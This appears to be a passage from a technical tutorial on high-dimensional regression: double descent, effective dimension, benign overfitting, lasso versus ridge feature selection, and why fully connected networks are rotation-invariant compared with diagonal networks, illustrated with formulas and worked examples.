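The peak can also distort an error estimate. With 1,250 samples and 1,000 features, the excess error of unpenalised least squares is 4 according to the formula. Five-fold cross-validation fits each model to only 1,000 of those samples, which is exactly at the peak, so the estimated error would be far larger.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the error of optimally tuned ridge regression never rises as samples are added. In the example, the best penalty is λ = 200 at every sample size. If a model's test error rises with more data, it therefore probably has too little regularisation.

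### Correlated features: counting directions instead of columns

If a laboratory measures each of 500 genes with two probes that always agree, the table has 1,000 columns but only 500 independent directions, so the error of unpenalised least squares peaks at 500 samples. Hastie and colleagues note that when features are redundant, γ, the ratio of features to samples, should be calculated from only the number of directions in which the features vary.

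Real features are rarely exact copies, but many directions may have very little variance. The effective dimension deals with this by counting each direction in proportion to how much of it the model keeps:

effective dimension = Σ a / (a + κ)

The sum runs over all p principal directions, and a is the variance of the features along each direction, which is an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. κ is the total penalty per sample from the previous section, including both the explicit and hidden penalties. For large tables, this sum agrees with the earlier definition, which summed the shrinkage factors.

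Suppose there are 20,000 features, the variance along the j-th direction is 1/j², and κ is 0.01. The first direction then counts as 0.99, the tenth as 0.5 and the hundredth as 0.01. The total is about 15.2, of which the last 19,900 directions contribute only about 1. Doubling the features to 40,000 in the same pattern would add less than 0.003.

Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, a lecture on the linear theory, links this number to the sample size:

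effective dimension = n − λ/κ

With 100 samples, κ = 0.01 therefore corresponds to an explicit penalty λ of about 0.85. Without one, κ shrinks until the effective dimension equals the number of samples.

The lecture also gives the error. Write f = a/(a + κ) for the share kept along a direction and F for the sum of f² over all directions. Then

variance = σ²F / (n − F)

bias² = Σ aθ²(1 − f)² / (1 − F/n)

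where θ is the true coefficient along the direction. In the example with λ = 0.85, F is about 7.4 and the variance is 0.08σ². With no penalty F is about 50 and the variance is 0.99σ². There are 200 features per sample in both cases, so p/n alone says little about how much harm the noise does.

The formulas also show where a peak will appear. Without a penalty, the shares f add up to n and no share exceeds one, so F cannot exceed n. The variance becomes very large when F is close to n, which requires about n directions with shares near one and the others near zero. This always happens at n = p, but it can also happen when n is much smaller than p.

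This example has 20,000 features. The whole signal lies in 50 strong directions, each with variance 1, and the other 19,950 directions are equally weak. The next table gives the excess error of the minimum-norm solution, again with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, for two levels of total variance in the weak directions.

| Samples | Weak directions hold 0.1% of the variance | Weak directions hold 9% of the variance |
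|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

When the weak directions hold almost no variance, the error peaks at 50 samples, even though there are 20,000 features. The errors at 25 and 100 samples match the earlier table at γ = 2 and γ = 0.5 if p counts only the 50 strong directions. When the weak directions hold 9% of the variance, their hidden penalty removes this peak. In both cases the error would rise without limit near 20,000 samples, but few studies with so many features will have that many samples.

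Gene-expression data rarely have such a clean break between strong and weak directions, so a real error curve may have a broad hump or none. The variances along the principal directions are worth checking, along with n and p, before fitting an unpenalised model.

Correlation can also make additional features useful. Hastie and colleagues studied a model in which a few hidden variables determine the label and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the error of the minimum-norm solution keeps falling as p grows past n. With very many features, the best ridge penalty approaches zero. When features are uncorrelated, by contrast, the minimum-norm solution eventually gets worse as features are added, and the best penalty is always positive.

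### When an exact fit to noisy labels does no harm

With 200 samples, the models in the second table fit every noisy label exactly and still have an excess error of about 0.3. If we knew which 50 directions were strong, ordinary least squares on those alone would have an error of 0.33. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when fitting noise exactly is harmless.

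A model that fits the training data exactly also fits the noise. If there are thousands of weak directions, the minimum-norm solution spreads the noise over them in tiny amounts. A new case's values along those directions are unrelated to those of the training cases, so the tiny contributions mostly cancel in its prediction.

Order the variances from largest to smallest and split them after the k-th. Bartlett and colleagues use two measures of how many directions the remainder effectively contains:

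r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both measures equal m. Bartlett and colleagues choose the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to further constants, the noise then adds

σ² ( k/n + n/R_k )

to the error, provided k is well below n. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k strong directions from n samples, and the second is the cost of hiding the noise in the weak ones. With 50 strong directions, 19,950 equally weak ones and 200 samples, the terms are 0.25 and 0.01.

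Good predictions also require the total variance, divided by the variance in the strongest direction, to be small compared with n. Otherwise the hidden penalty shrinks the signal too. Uncorrelated features fail this condition. At ten features per sample in the first table, the predictions are poor mainly because signal is lost, and the exact fit to the noise contributes only 0.11 of the error of 4.61.

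These conditions are hard to meet. For a fixed, infinite list of variances that fall like 1/jᵇ, with b > 1, an exact fit is never harmless in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues. The large-sample formulas imply that the variance settles near (b − 1)σ² as the number of samples grows, which is why it was about σ² in the example with b = 2. Among lists that fall like 1/(jᵇ logᶜ j), only those with b = 1 and c > 1 meet the conditions.

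An exact fit can be harmless under much broader conditions when the number of features, p, is finite and grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues show that even if the main variances fall very fast, adding a small equal variance in every direction can make an exact fit harmless. For this, p must grow faster than n, and the sum of the added variances must be well below n but not exponentially smaller than n. Independent measurement error in each feature has this form, so an exact fit may do less harm in noisy laboratory data than the decay of the main variances suggests.

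Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, extended the analysis to models with a penalty. In their bounds, the sum of the weak variances adds to λ. If that sum is much larger than n times the largest weak variance, an explicit penalty smaller than the sum changes the bounds only by a constant factor. If the sum is smaller than that, the model needs an explicit penalty. They also point out that any signal along the weak directions goes entirely into the error, so the result is useful only when most of the signal lies along the strong directions.

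"Harmless" here means that the excess error tends to zero under the stated conditions. With 50 or 200 samples, the unspecified constants can still matter a lot. A harmless exact fit also isn't necessarily the best choice. Belkin (2021) stresses in *Fit without fear* that good prediction doesn't require an exact fit, and that in some models a penalty is provably better. Hastie and colleagues proved this for ridge regression when the signal has no special alignment with the strong directions.

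### Exact fits that minimise something other than the sum of squares

Another way to choose among exact fits is to minimise the sum of |θⱼ|ᵗ for some exponent t. Setting t = 2 gives the minimum-norm solution, while t = 1 favours sparse coefficients. The choice matters for neural networks too, because popular training methods such as Adam can favour solutions that are small by a different measure than those favoured by plain gradient descent.

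Until recently, results for exponents other than 2 mostly required normally distributed features. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, removed this requirement for every t above 1, including the limit in which the method minimises the largest coefficient. They assume independent features without heavy tails, a small group of features that carries the signal and N weak features of equal variance. One of their conditions for a harmless exact fit is that n is much smaller than

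N^(2 − 2/t) for t below 2, or N for t of 2 and above.

At t = 2 this condition agrees with the result of Bartlett and colleagues, but it becomes much stricter as t approaches 1. With 200 samples, N must be well above 200 at t = 2, well above 2,800 at t = 1.5, and well above four trillion at t = 1.1. A second condition limits the variance of the weak features so that they don't absorb the signal. The conditions are sufficient, but an exact fit may be harmless even where they fail.

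At t = 1 the guarantee breaks down. Earlier work had shown that for normally distributed features, the excess error falls slowly to zero, roughly like σ²/log(p/n). Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case where each feature is either plus or minus a constant. There, with probability at least one fifth, the error is at least σ² log(n)/9, which grows with the number of samples. This happens because the penalty for fitting the noise with the weak features depends on the largest residual instead of the average squared residual, so a few extreme labels can distort the whole model. The construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, about ten trillion for 37 samples, so it won't arise in practice in this form. But it rules out a general guarantee based only on the variances and tails of the features.

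Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, independently proved error bounds for finite exponents above 1. One version needs only mild limits on extreme feature values. They also describe an earlier result for normally distributed features and a target that depends on a single feature, with p = n². In that result, the exact fit with exponent t = 1 has an error of order σ²/log n, while an exponent slightly above 1 brings the error close to order σ²/n.

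The method with the strongest preference for sparse models does worse on the sparsest possible target because a sparse exact fit concentrates the noise in a few features, where it does more damage. Researchers normally use sparse methods that don't require an exact fit, which avoids this problem.

### In neural networks the peak follows parameters and training

Hastie and colleagues also analysed networks like the one in the first section, with random hidden units and one fitted weight per unit. For certain activation functions, the limiting bias and variance are the same as for uncorrelated features, except that p is now the number of hidden units. The number of original inputs doesn't affect them. The peak occurs where the number of hidden units equals the number of samples, which is also where the training error reached zero in the first section's example.

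When training adjusts all the layers, counting parameters is no longer enough to locate the boundary. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports on fully connected networks trained to classify handwritten digits on 10,000 images of 784 pixels each. The smallest of these networks to fit every training label had 27,562 parameters, about 2.8 per sample. Test accuracy was 95.4% at that size and rose to 96.9% with 93 parameters per sample.

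An influential proposal replaces the parameter count with "effective model complexity", roughly the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The peak appears where this number is close to n. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a peak can also appear during training, even if the network and data stay the same. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes experiments in which the peak grew with the share of wrong labels. This fits the linear formulas, where the peak disappears if the noise variance σ² is zero.

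In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested how much the peak depends on training. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on 50,000 small colour images and replaced 20% of the labels with random ones. Each image has 3,072 input values, so there were about 16 times as many samples as features. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, test error still peaked near the width at which the networks began to fit every label.

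They then added random noise to each training step, so that the network kept moving among plausible settings of its weights, and averaged the predictions from eight such runs. The averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak. With completely random labels, the test loss at one width near the peak was 8.66 for individual networks trained in the usual way and 2.30 for the average. 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10, the best possible loss when ten classes are equally likely.

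Cheng and Spiegel conclude that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network instead of an average over plausible ones. The linear case supports this, since variance causes the peak there. However, their noisy training method also favors small weights, so averaging may not account for the whole effect. When they instead averaged ordinary networks trained with 20% label noise, classification error no longer rose between two widths near the peak if the average included 32 or more networks. With completely random labels, the test loss still rose after they averaged 16 networks.

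The training procedure also mattered in a physical system. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a hardware learning network with 32 adjustable parameters. Its test error peaked at five training samples, or 6.4 parameters per sample, and the peak disappeared when the researchers changed one element of the training procedure. They attribute the peak's unusual position to the network's small size and to constraints such as non-negative parameters. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) reports that the error measure minimised in training also affects whether a peak appears and what shape it has.

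No theory yet predicts where the peak occurs for deep networks in general. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the linear, random-feature and kernel cases as rigorously understood and the deep nonlinear case as open.

When a fully connected network is trained on a table with more features than samples, the peak may never appear as the network gets wider. With 20,000 genes and 200 patients, a single hidden unit has 20,000 weights, enough to fit the labels exactly. Every width is past the point where exact fits begin, so a smooth error curve across widths doesn't show that the network has enough samples.

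## When does selecting a few features beat shrinking all of them?

Selecting features works best when the label depends strongly on a few of them. Ridge regression usually predicts better when the label depends weakly on many features, or when the individual effects are too small to distinguish from chance.

The lasso is the standard way to select features in a linear model. It minimises

‖y − Xθ‖² + λ₁ Σ|θⱼ|

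where λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The elastic net adds the ridge term λ Σθⱼ², so it can behave like either method. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* points out that older selection methods, such as trying every subset of features, become infeasible when p is large. The lasso is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently even with thousands of features.

### Why coefficients become exactly zero

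If a feature's column has a sum of squares of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other columns, ridge regression changes its least-squares coefficient z to z/(1 + λ), which is zero only if z is zero. The lasso moves z towards zero by λ₁/2 and stops if it reaches zero. With λ and λ₁ both set to 1, ridge turns coefficients of 3 and 0.4 into 1.5 and 0.2, while the lasso turns them into 2.5 and 0.

Ridge and the lasso differ in how they penalise small coefficients. Under ridge, a coefficient of 0.01 adds only 0.0001λ to the penalty, so even a tiny improvement in fit justifies it. Under the lasso it adds 0.01λ₁, so a feature stays out of the model unless the improvement in fit per unit of coefficient exceeds λ₁.

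In the three-feature example, the absolute values of the coefficients in an exact fit (t, t, 1 − t) sum to 1 + t when t is between 0 and 1, and to more than 1 for any other t. The sum is therefore smallest at t = 0, which gives (0, 0, 1) and uses only the third feature, whereas the minimum-norm solution (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) uses all three. With λ₁ = 1 the lasso gives (0, 0, 0.75), and with λ = 1 ridge gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

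*lassopack* (2019), a paper on software for these methods, explains geometrically why some coefficients become zero. With two features, limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values confines them to a diamond with its corners on the axes. The best fit within the diamond often lies at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Limiting the sum of squares confines them to a disc, which has no corners, so the best fit rarely has a coefficient of exactly zero.

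Knight and Bajaj (2026) note in *Choosing the Right Regularizer for Applied ML* that, in Bayesian terms, the lasso solution is the most probable set of coefficients if each one comes from a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharper peak at zero than the normal distribution behind ridge regression, and it also makes large coefficients more likely.

### How many samples does it take to find the relevant features?

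There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000. Naming one of these sets takes only about 111 bits, so in principle a few hundred informative samples could be enough to identify it. For s relevant features among p, the number of samples needed is of order s log p.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found the exact threshold for the lasso when the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance:

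n > 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

where log is the natural logarithm. Under the conditions below, the probability that the lasso finds exactly the relevant features, with the right signs, tends to one above this threshold as the problem grows. Below the threshold it tends to zero.

With s = 10 relevant features among p = 10,000, the threshold is about 195 samples, or 2% of the number of features. Increasing p to a million raises it only to about 287, but 50 relevant features among 10,000 raise it to about 972. Each additional relevant feature therefore adds about 20 samples to the threshold, while adding irrelevant features raises it little.

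By the same formula, 200 patients with 20,000 genes each are enough to find about nine relevant genes. The 37 blood samples with 5,000 methylation features from the first section are enough to find one relevant feature, but just too few to find two. These figures are rough guides, because the theorem describes what happens as problems become very large.

Wainwright also ran simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features. The share of successful recoveries rose steeply near the predicted threshold, and more steeply with more features. But the threshold was close to p or above it in these simulations, so they don't directly test the formula when n is far below p.

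### Conditions on effect size and correlation

The smallest relevant effect must be large compared with

σ √( log(p − s) / n )

for features with variance one. With 10,000 features and 195 samples, this is about 0.22σ. Ten equal effects that together explain half the variance of the label have a size of 0.32σ each. That is not much larger, so exact recovery would be doubtful even though the sample size meets the threshold.

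The irrelevant features also must not resemble the relevant ones too closely. When we predict each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than one, by some margin ε.

The condition can fail even when all the correlations are weak. Suppose there are ten independent relevant features, all with positive effects, and one irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.11 with each. The coefficients sum to 1.1, so the condition fails, although the relevant features explain only 12% of the irrelevant feature's variance. The lasso shrinks all ten relevant coefficients, which leaves part of each effect unexplained. The irrelevant feature correlates with all ten unexplained parts, so the lasso selects it however much data there is.

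If the correlations are 0.05 instead, the condition holds with ε = 0.5. Wainwright's theorem then requires at least four times as many samples, or about 750, to guarantee recovery, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Biological data often violate the condition. A study cited in *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) found frequent violations in gene-expression, methylation and microRNA data from three types of cancer.

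Accurate prediction requires weaker conditions than exact recovery of the relevant features. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, note that the lasso's prediction error vanishes if s log(p)/n tends to zero, and that correlations among features matter less for prediction than for selection. Zhang (2009), in *Some Sharp Performance Bounds for Least Squares Regression with L1 Regularization*, proved that discarding non-zero coefficients below a suitable cut-off can recover the relevant features even when the correlation condition fails.

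The lasso also needs a substantial penalty. *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded* (2025) shows that when p is at least n and the two grow in proportion, the error in the lasso's coefficients stays bounded only if the number of selected features stays clearly below n, whatever the true coefficients are. Ridge regression has no such limit. A ridge penalty near zero can work well on a wide table, but a lasso penalty near zero leads to the sparse exact fits that did badly in the previous section.

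### Why ridge needs more samples as irrelevant features accumulate

Rotating all the inputs together doesn't change the inner products between samples or, therefore, ridge regression's predictions. This makes ridge rotation-invariant, so it can't favour the original features over any other set of perpendicular directions. The lasso can favour the original features because the corners of its diamond-shaped constraint region lie on their axes.

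*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) analyzes logistic regression, which uses a linear model to predict the probability of a yes-or-no label. With a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, a number of samples proportional to log p, where p is the number of features, is enough to predict almost as well as the best model based on a few features. The constant of proportionality depends on the number of relevant features, the size of their coefficients and the accuracy required.

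Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem where the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to p. In this problem, the label is 1 if one particular feature exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise, with no noise. A rotation-invariant method must do equally well when the problem is rotated so that the label depends on a different direction. It therefore has to search every direction in p-dimensional space, while a selection method only has to consider p features. The next section explains why Ng's result also covers many neural networks.

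Ng tested both penalties with 100 training samples and up to 1,000 features, using 30 of the samples to choose the penalty's strength. When only one feature was relevant, the error rate with the absolute-value penalty stayed very low as the number of features grew, while with the squared penalty it rapidly approached 0.5, the rate of random guessing. The absolute-value penalty also did clearly better when three features were relevant, and when each feature was half as relevant as the one before.

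The linear requirement is a worst case. In the previous section's example with 50 strong directions, 200 samples were enough for good predictions without selecting features. Similarly, Ng notes that support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible, can work well with a huge number of features if the gap is wide compared with the overall spread of the data. But irrelevant features increase the spread without widening the gap.

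### How sparse does the target have to be?

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) derives formulas for how the benefit of selection depends on sparsity. The paper is about reconstructing the image a person is looking at from a brain scan, which involves linear models that predict image features from brain activity. The theory assumes independent inputs, only a fraction of which affect the label, all equally. The selection method keeps the inputs most correlated with the label and fits a tuned ridge regression to them.

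The table gives the expected squared error from these formulas when selection keeps the best number of features. The noiseless labels have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, so predicting the mean has an error of 1.01.

| n/p | Ridge on all features | Selection, 8% relevant | Selection, 1% relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Ridge regression's error does not depend on how many features are relevant. At one sample per five features, selection removes nearly all the avoidable error if 1% of the features matter, but it helps little if 8% do. This agrees with Wainwright's threshold, which for 1,000 features is about 149 samples if ten are relevant and 1,173 if 80 are. So 200 samples are enough only when ten features are relevant.

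At n/p = 0.8, the 800 samples are still too few to identify all 80 relevant features exactly, but selection cuts the error by about four fifths. It keeps a little under half of all the features, including about 99% of the relevant ones, so discarding half of the irrelevant features can be enough to improve prediction.

Selection increases the error when the target depends on enough of the features, because the discarded ones contain too much of the signal. If 40% of the features are relevant and n/p is 0.2, keeping about half of the features gives an error of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for ridge regression on all of them.

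Heavy noise can also remove the benefit of selection. Otsuka and colleagues estimate that the noise in their brain recordings has a standard deviation about five times that of the signal. With that much noise, n/p at 0.2 and 1% of features relevant, the formulas give an error of about 25.99 with or without selection, compared with 26 for predicting the mean. On real scans with 150 to 1,200 training samples, selection reduced the error only modestly when the targets came from an image-recognition network, and not at all when they came from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, whose features tend to spread information across many units.

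### Weak signals

Selection can fail even when the target is sparse. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 independent features matter, each with an effect of 0.1, and the noise has variance 1. Together they explain half the variance of the label. With 200 samples, however, the largest apparent effect among the 9,900 irrelevant features is about 0.4 by chance. A lasso penalty large enough to exclude the irrelevant features also excludes almost all the relevant ones.

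Shen and Xiu studied a limit in which p grows and the total signal shrinks until predicting zero is almost as good as the best possible method. They proved that ridge regression still beats predicting zero over a wide range of penalties, and that cross-validation can find a good penalty. The best lasso penalty removes every feature, so the lasso never beats predicting zero, even if most of the true coefficients are exactly zero.

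Ridge's advantage is necessarily small in this limit. In the example with 100 effects of 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives tuned ridge an excess error of 0.99, compared with 1 for predicting the mean. Small gains can still be valuable in fields such as forecasting financial returns.

Shen and Xiu also examined six economic datasets on subjects such as stock returns, economic growth and crime. The signals were weak in four of them when the baseline was a model that predicts a constant, and in all six when the baseline already included the variables economic theory suggests.

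### Is it worth betting on sparsity?

Some statisticians recommend sparse methods even when nobody knows whether the target is sparse. *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012) describes this "bet on sparsity" principle, which Friedman and colleagues proposed in 2004. They argued that no method does well on dense targets, so a researcher loses little by using a method that works only on sparse ones. *lassopack* cites a supporting theorem by Dicker, which says that for dense targets, no method can beat a constant prediction as p/n grows without limit.

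The argument is convincing when features are largely uncorrelated, but weaker when they are strongly correlated, because ridge regression can then predict some dense targets well from few samples.

Many targets have both a sparse part and a dense part. A disease, for example, may depend strongly on three genes and weakly on thousands. Zhang shows that the ordinary lasso may be suboptimal for such targets and proposes a second fit without penalising the features with large coefficients. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the "lava" penalty for this case, which models the coefficients as the sum of a sparse part and a dense part.

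### Correlated features and the elastic net

If two columns are identical and together need a coefficient of 1, the lasso penalty is the same for (1, 0), (½, ½) and any other non-negative split. The elastic net adds a squared penalty, which is 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½), so it divides the weight equally. When columns are similar but not identical, the lasso tends to select one from each group, and small changes in the data can change which one. The elastic net tends to keep the group together, and it can select more features than there are samples, which the lasso generally can't.

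Knight and Bajaj compared the methods in 134,400 simulations. With strongly correlated features and weak signals, the lasso found 18% of the relevant features, while the elastic net found 93%. These percentages don't account for the irrelevant features each method selected, and the elastic net usually selects more features overall. The simulations weren't designed specifically for tables with fewer samples than features. With at least 78 samples per feature, ridge, the lasso and the elastic net predicted almost equally well.

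But strong correlation doesn't always make the lasso predict badly. Bratsberg and colleagues analyse the lasso in a hidden-factor model like the one in the previous section, whose factors could be, for example, biological pathways. The target is dense, because the best linear model uses nearly every feature. They still proved an upper bound on the lasso's prediction error at the training inputs, and this bound improves as p grows. A few features can stand in for the hidden factors, so the lasso doesn't need the rest.

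How much this hurts prediction depends on the measurement noise. Suppose a label equals one hidden factor with variance 1, and each feature measures that factor with independent noise of variance 1. The best prediction from one feature leaves half of the factor's variance unexplained, while ten features leave 9% and a hundred leave 1%. In this case, averaging over many features is much better than selecting a few. If the noise variance is 0.01, a single feature leaves only 1%.

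Bratsberg and colleagues also reran a well-known example with six features and two hidden factors. The elastic net came closer to the true coefficients, but the lasso predicted new labels better. They therefore warn against reading biological meaning into a sparse model just because it predicts well. Conversely, Shen and Xiu warn that if ridge predicts better than the lasso, the true effects may still be few, but weak. Comparing the two methods' test errors can show which to use for prediction, but it can't establish whether the target is sparse.

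## What can a fully connected network learn from fewer samples than inputs?

When the features are uncorrelated and the label depends on only a few of them, a fully connected network trained in the standard way learns little until it has about as many samples as features. Extra width or depth doesn't help. Like ridge regression, such a network is rotation-invariant, so it can't favour the original features over other directions.

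### Why a fully connected first layer ignores the axes

A rotation is a change of axes that leaves all inner products unchanged. For example, we could replace the expression levels a and b of two genes with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

Suppose one laboratory trains a network on inputs x, and another trains the same network on the rotated inputs Ux with the same labels. The first laboratory draws its first-layer weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variances. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, give a short proof that both laboratories end up with the same predictions:

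1. Let the second laboratory start from a rotated copy of the first one's weights, so that each first-layer weight vector w becomes Uw. All later layers start out identical.
2. Each first-layer unit computes an inner product, and (Uw)·(Ux) = w·x. Every unit therefore has the same value in both networks, and both make the same errors.
3. The gradient for w from one sample is x times a number that depends only on those values and the label. In the second network it is Ux times the same number. After a gradient step, the second network's first-layer weights are still a rotated copy, and the later layers still match.
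4. The same holds after every further step, so the second network's prediction for Ux always equals the first network's prediction for x.

Rotating a normal distribution with equal variances doesn't change it, so the rotated starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Therefore, if the second laboratory draws its own random weights, its predictions have the same distribution as the first laboratory's.

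The proof does not depend on the number of later layers or their activation functions. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that the proof also covers momentum, changing step sizes and weight decay (a ridge penalty on a network's weights).

### One relevant feature among many

Warmuth and colleagues use this property to show how badly such networks do on a very simple problem. Its inputs come from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. The columns are perpendicular too, so any two features agree on exactly half of the samples. In the smallest useful example, the label equals feature 2:

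| Sample | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a method trains on the first two samples. The minimum-norm solution has coefficients (0, ½, 0, ½), because features 2 and 4 both match the two labels. It predicts 0 for samples 3 and 4, so its squared error on each is 1. A method that compares single columns with the labels is also left with features 2 and 4, but sample 3 would rule one of them out.

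A larger rotation-invariant network can't do better. Dividing a p-by-p Hadamard matrix by √p gives a rotation, and applying it to the inputs leaves each sample with a single non-zero feature that no other sample shares. The network has to make the same predictions on the rotated inputs as on the original ones, even though the rotated training inputs share no non-zero features with the remaining inputs.

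To make sure that the labels give nothing away either, Warmuth and colleagues multiply each sample and its label by 1 or −1 at random. If the relevant feature was originally the column of 1s, the labels are now coin tosses. The best prediction for an unseen sample is 0, with a squared error of 1. After n training samples, the average error over all p samples is therefore at least

1 − n/p

For any other relevant feature, with the samples in random order, the bound is 1 − n/(p − 1). It is slightly lower because half of all the labels are 1, so the labels already seen give a little information about the rest.

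With p = 1,024 and n = 512, the error averaged over training and unseen samples is at least 0.5, even if the network fits the training samples perfectly. On the 512 unseen samples, the error is 1, the same as always predicting 0. Comparing columns with the labels would identify the relevant feature from about 20 random samples, since on average only about 0.001 other columns would match all 20 labels by chance.

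Perpendicular samples are unusual, but normally distributed features give a similar result. If the features are independent with variance one and the label is a noiseless linear function with variance one, a fully connected network trained as above has an average error of at least (1 − n/p)² over p samples, n of them used for training. The minimum-norm solution reaches this bound. Its error is zero on the training samples and 1 − n/p on new ones, as in the noiseless case of Hastie and colleagues' formula. On this problem, therefore, no such network of any depth can beat the minimum-norm solution on average.

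If the label equals one feature, a method that looks for the column containing the same number as the label needs only one sample. But that method would fail if the label contained any noise or depended on two features.

### A network with one chain per input

Warmuth and colleagues contrast this with a network that has hardly any connections. Each input passes through its own chain of two links, with weights u and v, and the output is the sum of the chains. They call this network "spindly", and others call it a diagonal network. It can represent only linear models, with coefficients θ = uv. But when trained by gradient descent, it has an error of order (log p)/n on the one-feature problem.

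For p = 1,024 and n = 512, the rate (log p)/n is about 0.014, up to an unspecified constant. Its proof assumes features between 0 and 1, clipped predictions and a single pass through the data. Warmuth and colleagues therefore also derived a lower bound of ¼(1 − n/(p − 1)), or about 0.125 here, for rotation-invariant methods on features recoded as 0 and 1. In their simulations, the chain network also learned quickly from features of 1 and −1.

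The advantage comes from how the product uv changes during training. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to θ, a small step of size h changes u by −hvg and v by −hug. When u and v are equal, the coefficient changes by about

−2hθg

In an ordinary linear model, a coefficient changes by −hg whatever its current value, but in the chain network the change is proportional to the coefficient. Coefficients that have started to grow therefore grow faster, while the others barely change.

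Suppose there are 1,001 uncorrelated features and as many samples. One feature has a true effect of 1 and the others have none, but noise with a variance of about 10 gives each of the others a least-squares coefficient of 0.1. (About half of these coefficients would really be negative, but the arithmetic is simpler if they are all positive.) Gradient descent on an ordinary linear model, started from zero, moves every coefficient the same fraction of the way to its least-squares value. The best fraction is 1/11, which gives an excess error of 0.91, only slightly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

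If all coefficients in the chain network start at 0.001, the irrelevant ones grow to only about 0.003 each by the time the relevant one reaches 0.99. The excess error is then about 0.01. If training continues, the irrelevant coefficients eventually reach 0.1, which raises the error to 10, so training has to stop early.

The starting weights matter too. If both weights in a chain start at zero, neither ever changes. Coefficients that start positive stay positive, so versions that allow negative coefficients subtract a second set of weights from the first.

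Weight decay gives the network the same preference without early stopping. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a chain network with weight decay is equivalent to the lasso. For a coefficient θ = uv, the penalty u² + v² is smallest when u and v are equally large, and it then equals 2|θ|. A squared penalty on the chain weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the coefficients, so the network also has the lasso's weaknesses, such as an unstable choice among strongly correlated features.

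### Noise extends the disadvantage beyond n = p

The bound 1 − n/p falls to zero when there are as many samples as features. It might seem that rotation invariance stops mattering there, but Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that it still matters if the labels are noisy. When one feature with an effect of 1 is relevant and n is a multiple of p, the excess error of any rotation-invariant method is at least

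((p − 1)/p) × σ² / (σ² + n/p)

This theorem's inputs are repeated copies of a randomly rotated set of perpendicular samples. With n = p = 1,001 and noise variance 10, the bound is 0.91, so ordinary gradient descent in the last example did as well as any rotation-invariant method could.

For 1,024 features, noise variance 1 and 100 samples per feature, the bound is 0.0099. In the same setting, a method closely related to the chain network, which also changes each coefficient roughly in proportion to its size, has an error of at most 0.0010 with 95% probability. Warmuth and colleagues prove this only for about 85 or more samples per feature, but the method did much better than the guarantee in their simulations.

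They also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. They trained two versions of a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. One had an ordinary fully connected first layer, and the other had a chain in place of each first-layer connection. Both classified 85% of the test images correctly. When they added 784 columns of random noise to the inputs, the chain version still reached 85%, but the ordinary one fell to 71%.

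The first-layer weights explain the difference. In the ordinary network, the largest weight per input averaged 0.063 for pixels and 0.057 for noise columns, so the network used both about equally. In the chain version, the averages were 0.018 for pixels and 0.0025 for noise columns. When the researchers also added ten columns that indicated the correct class, the chain version reached 100% accuracy and the ordinary network 98%.

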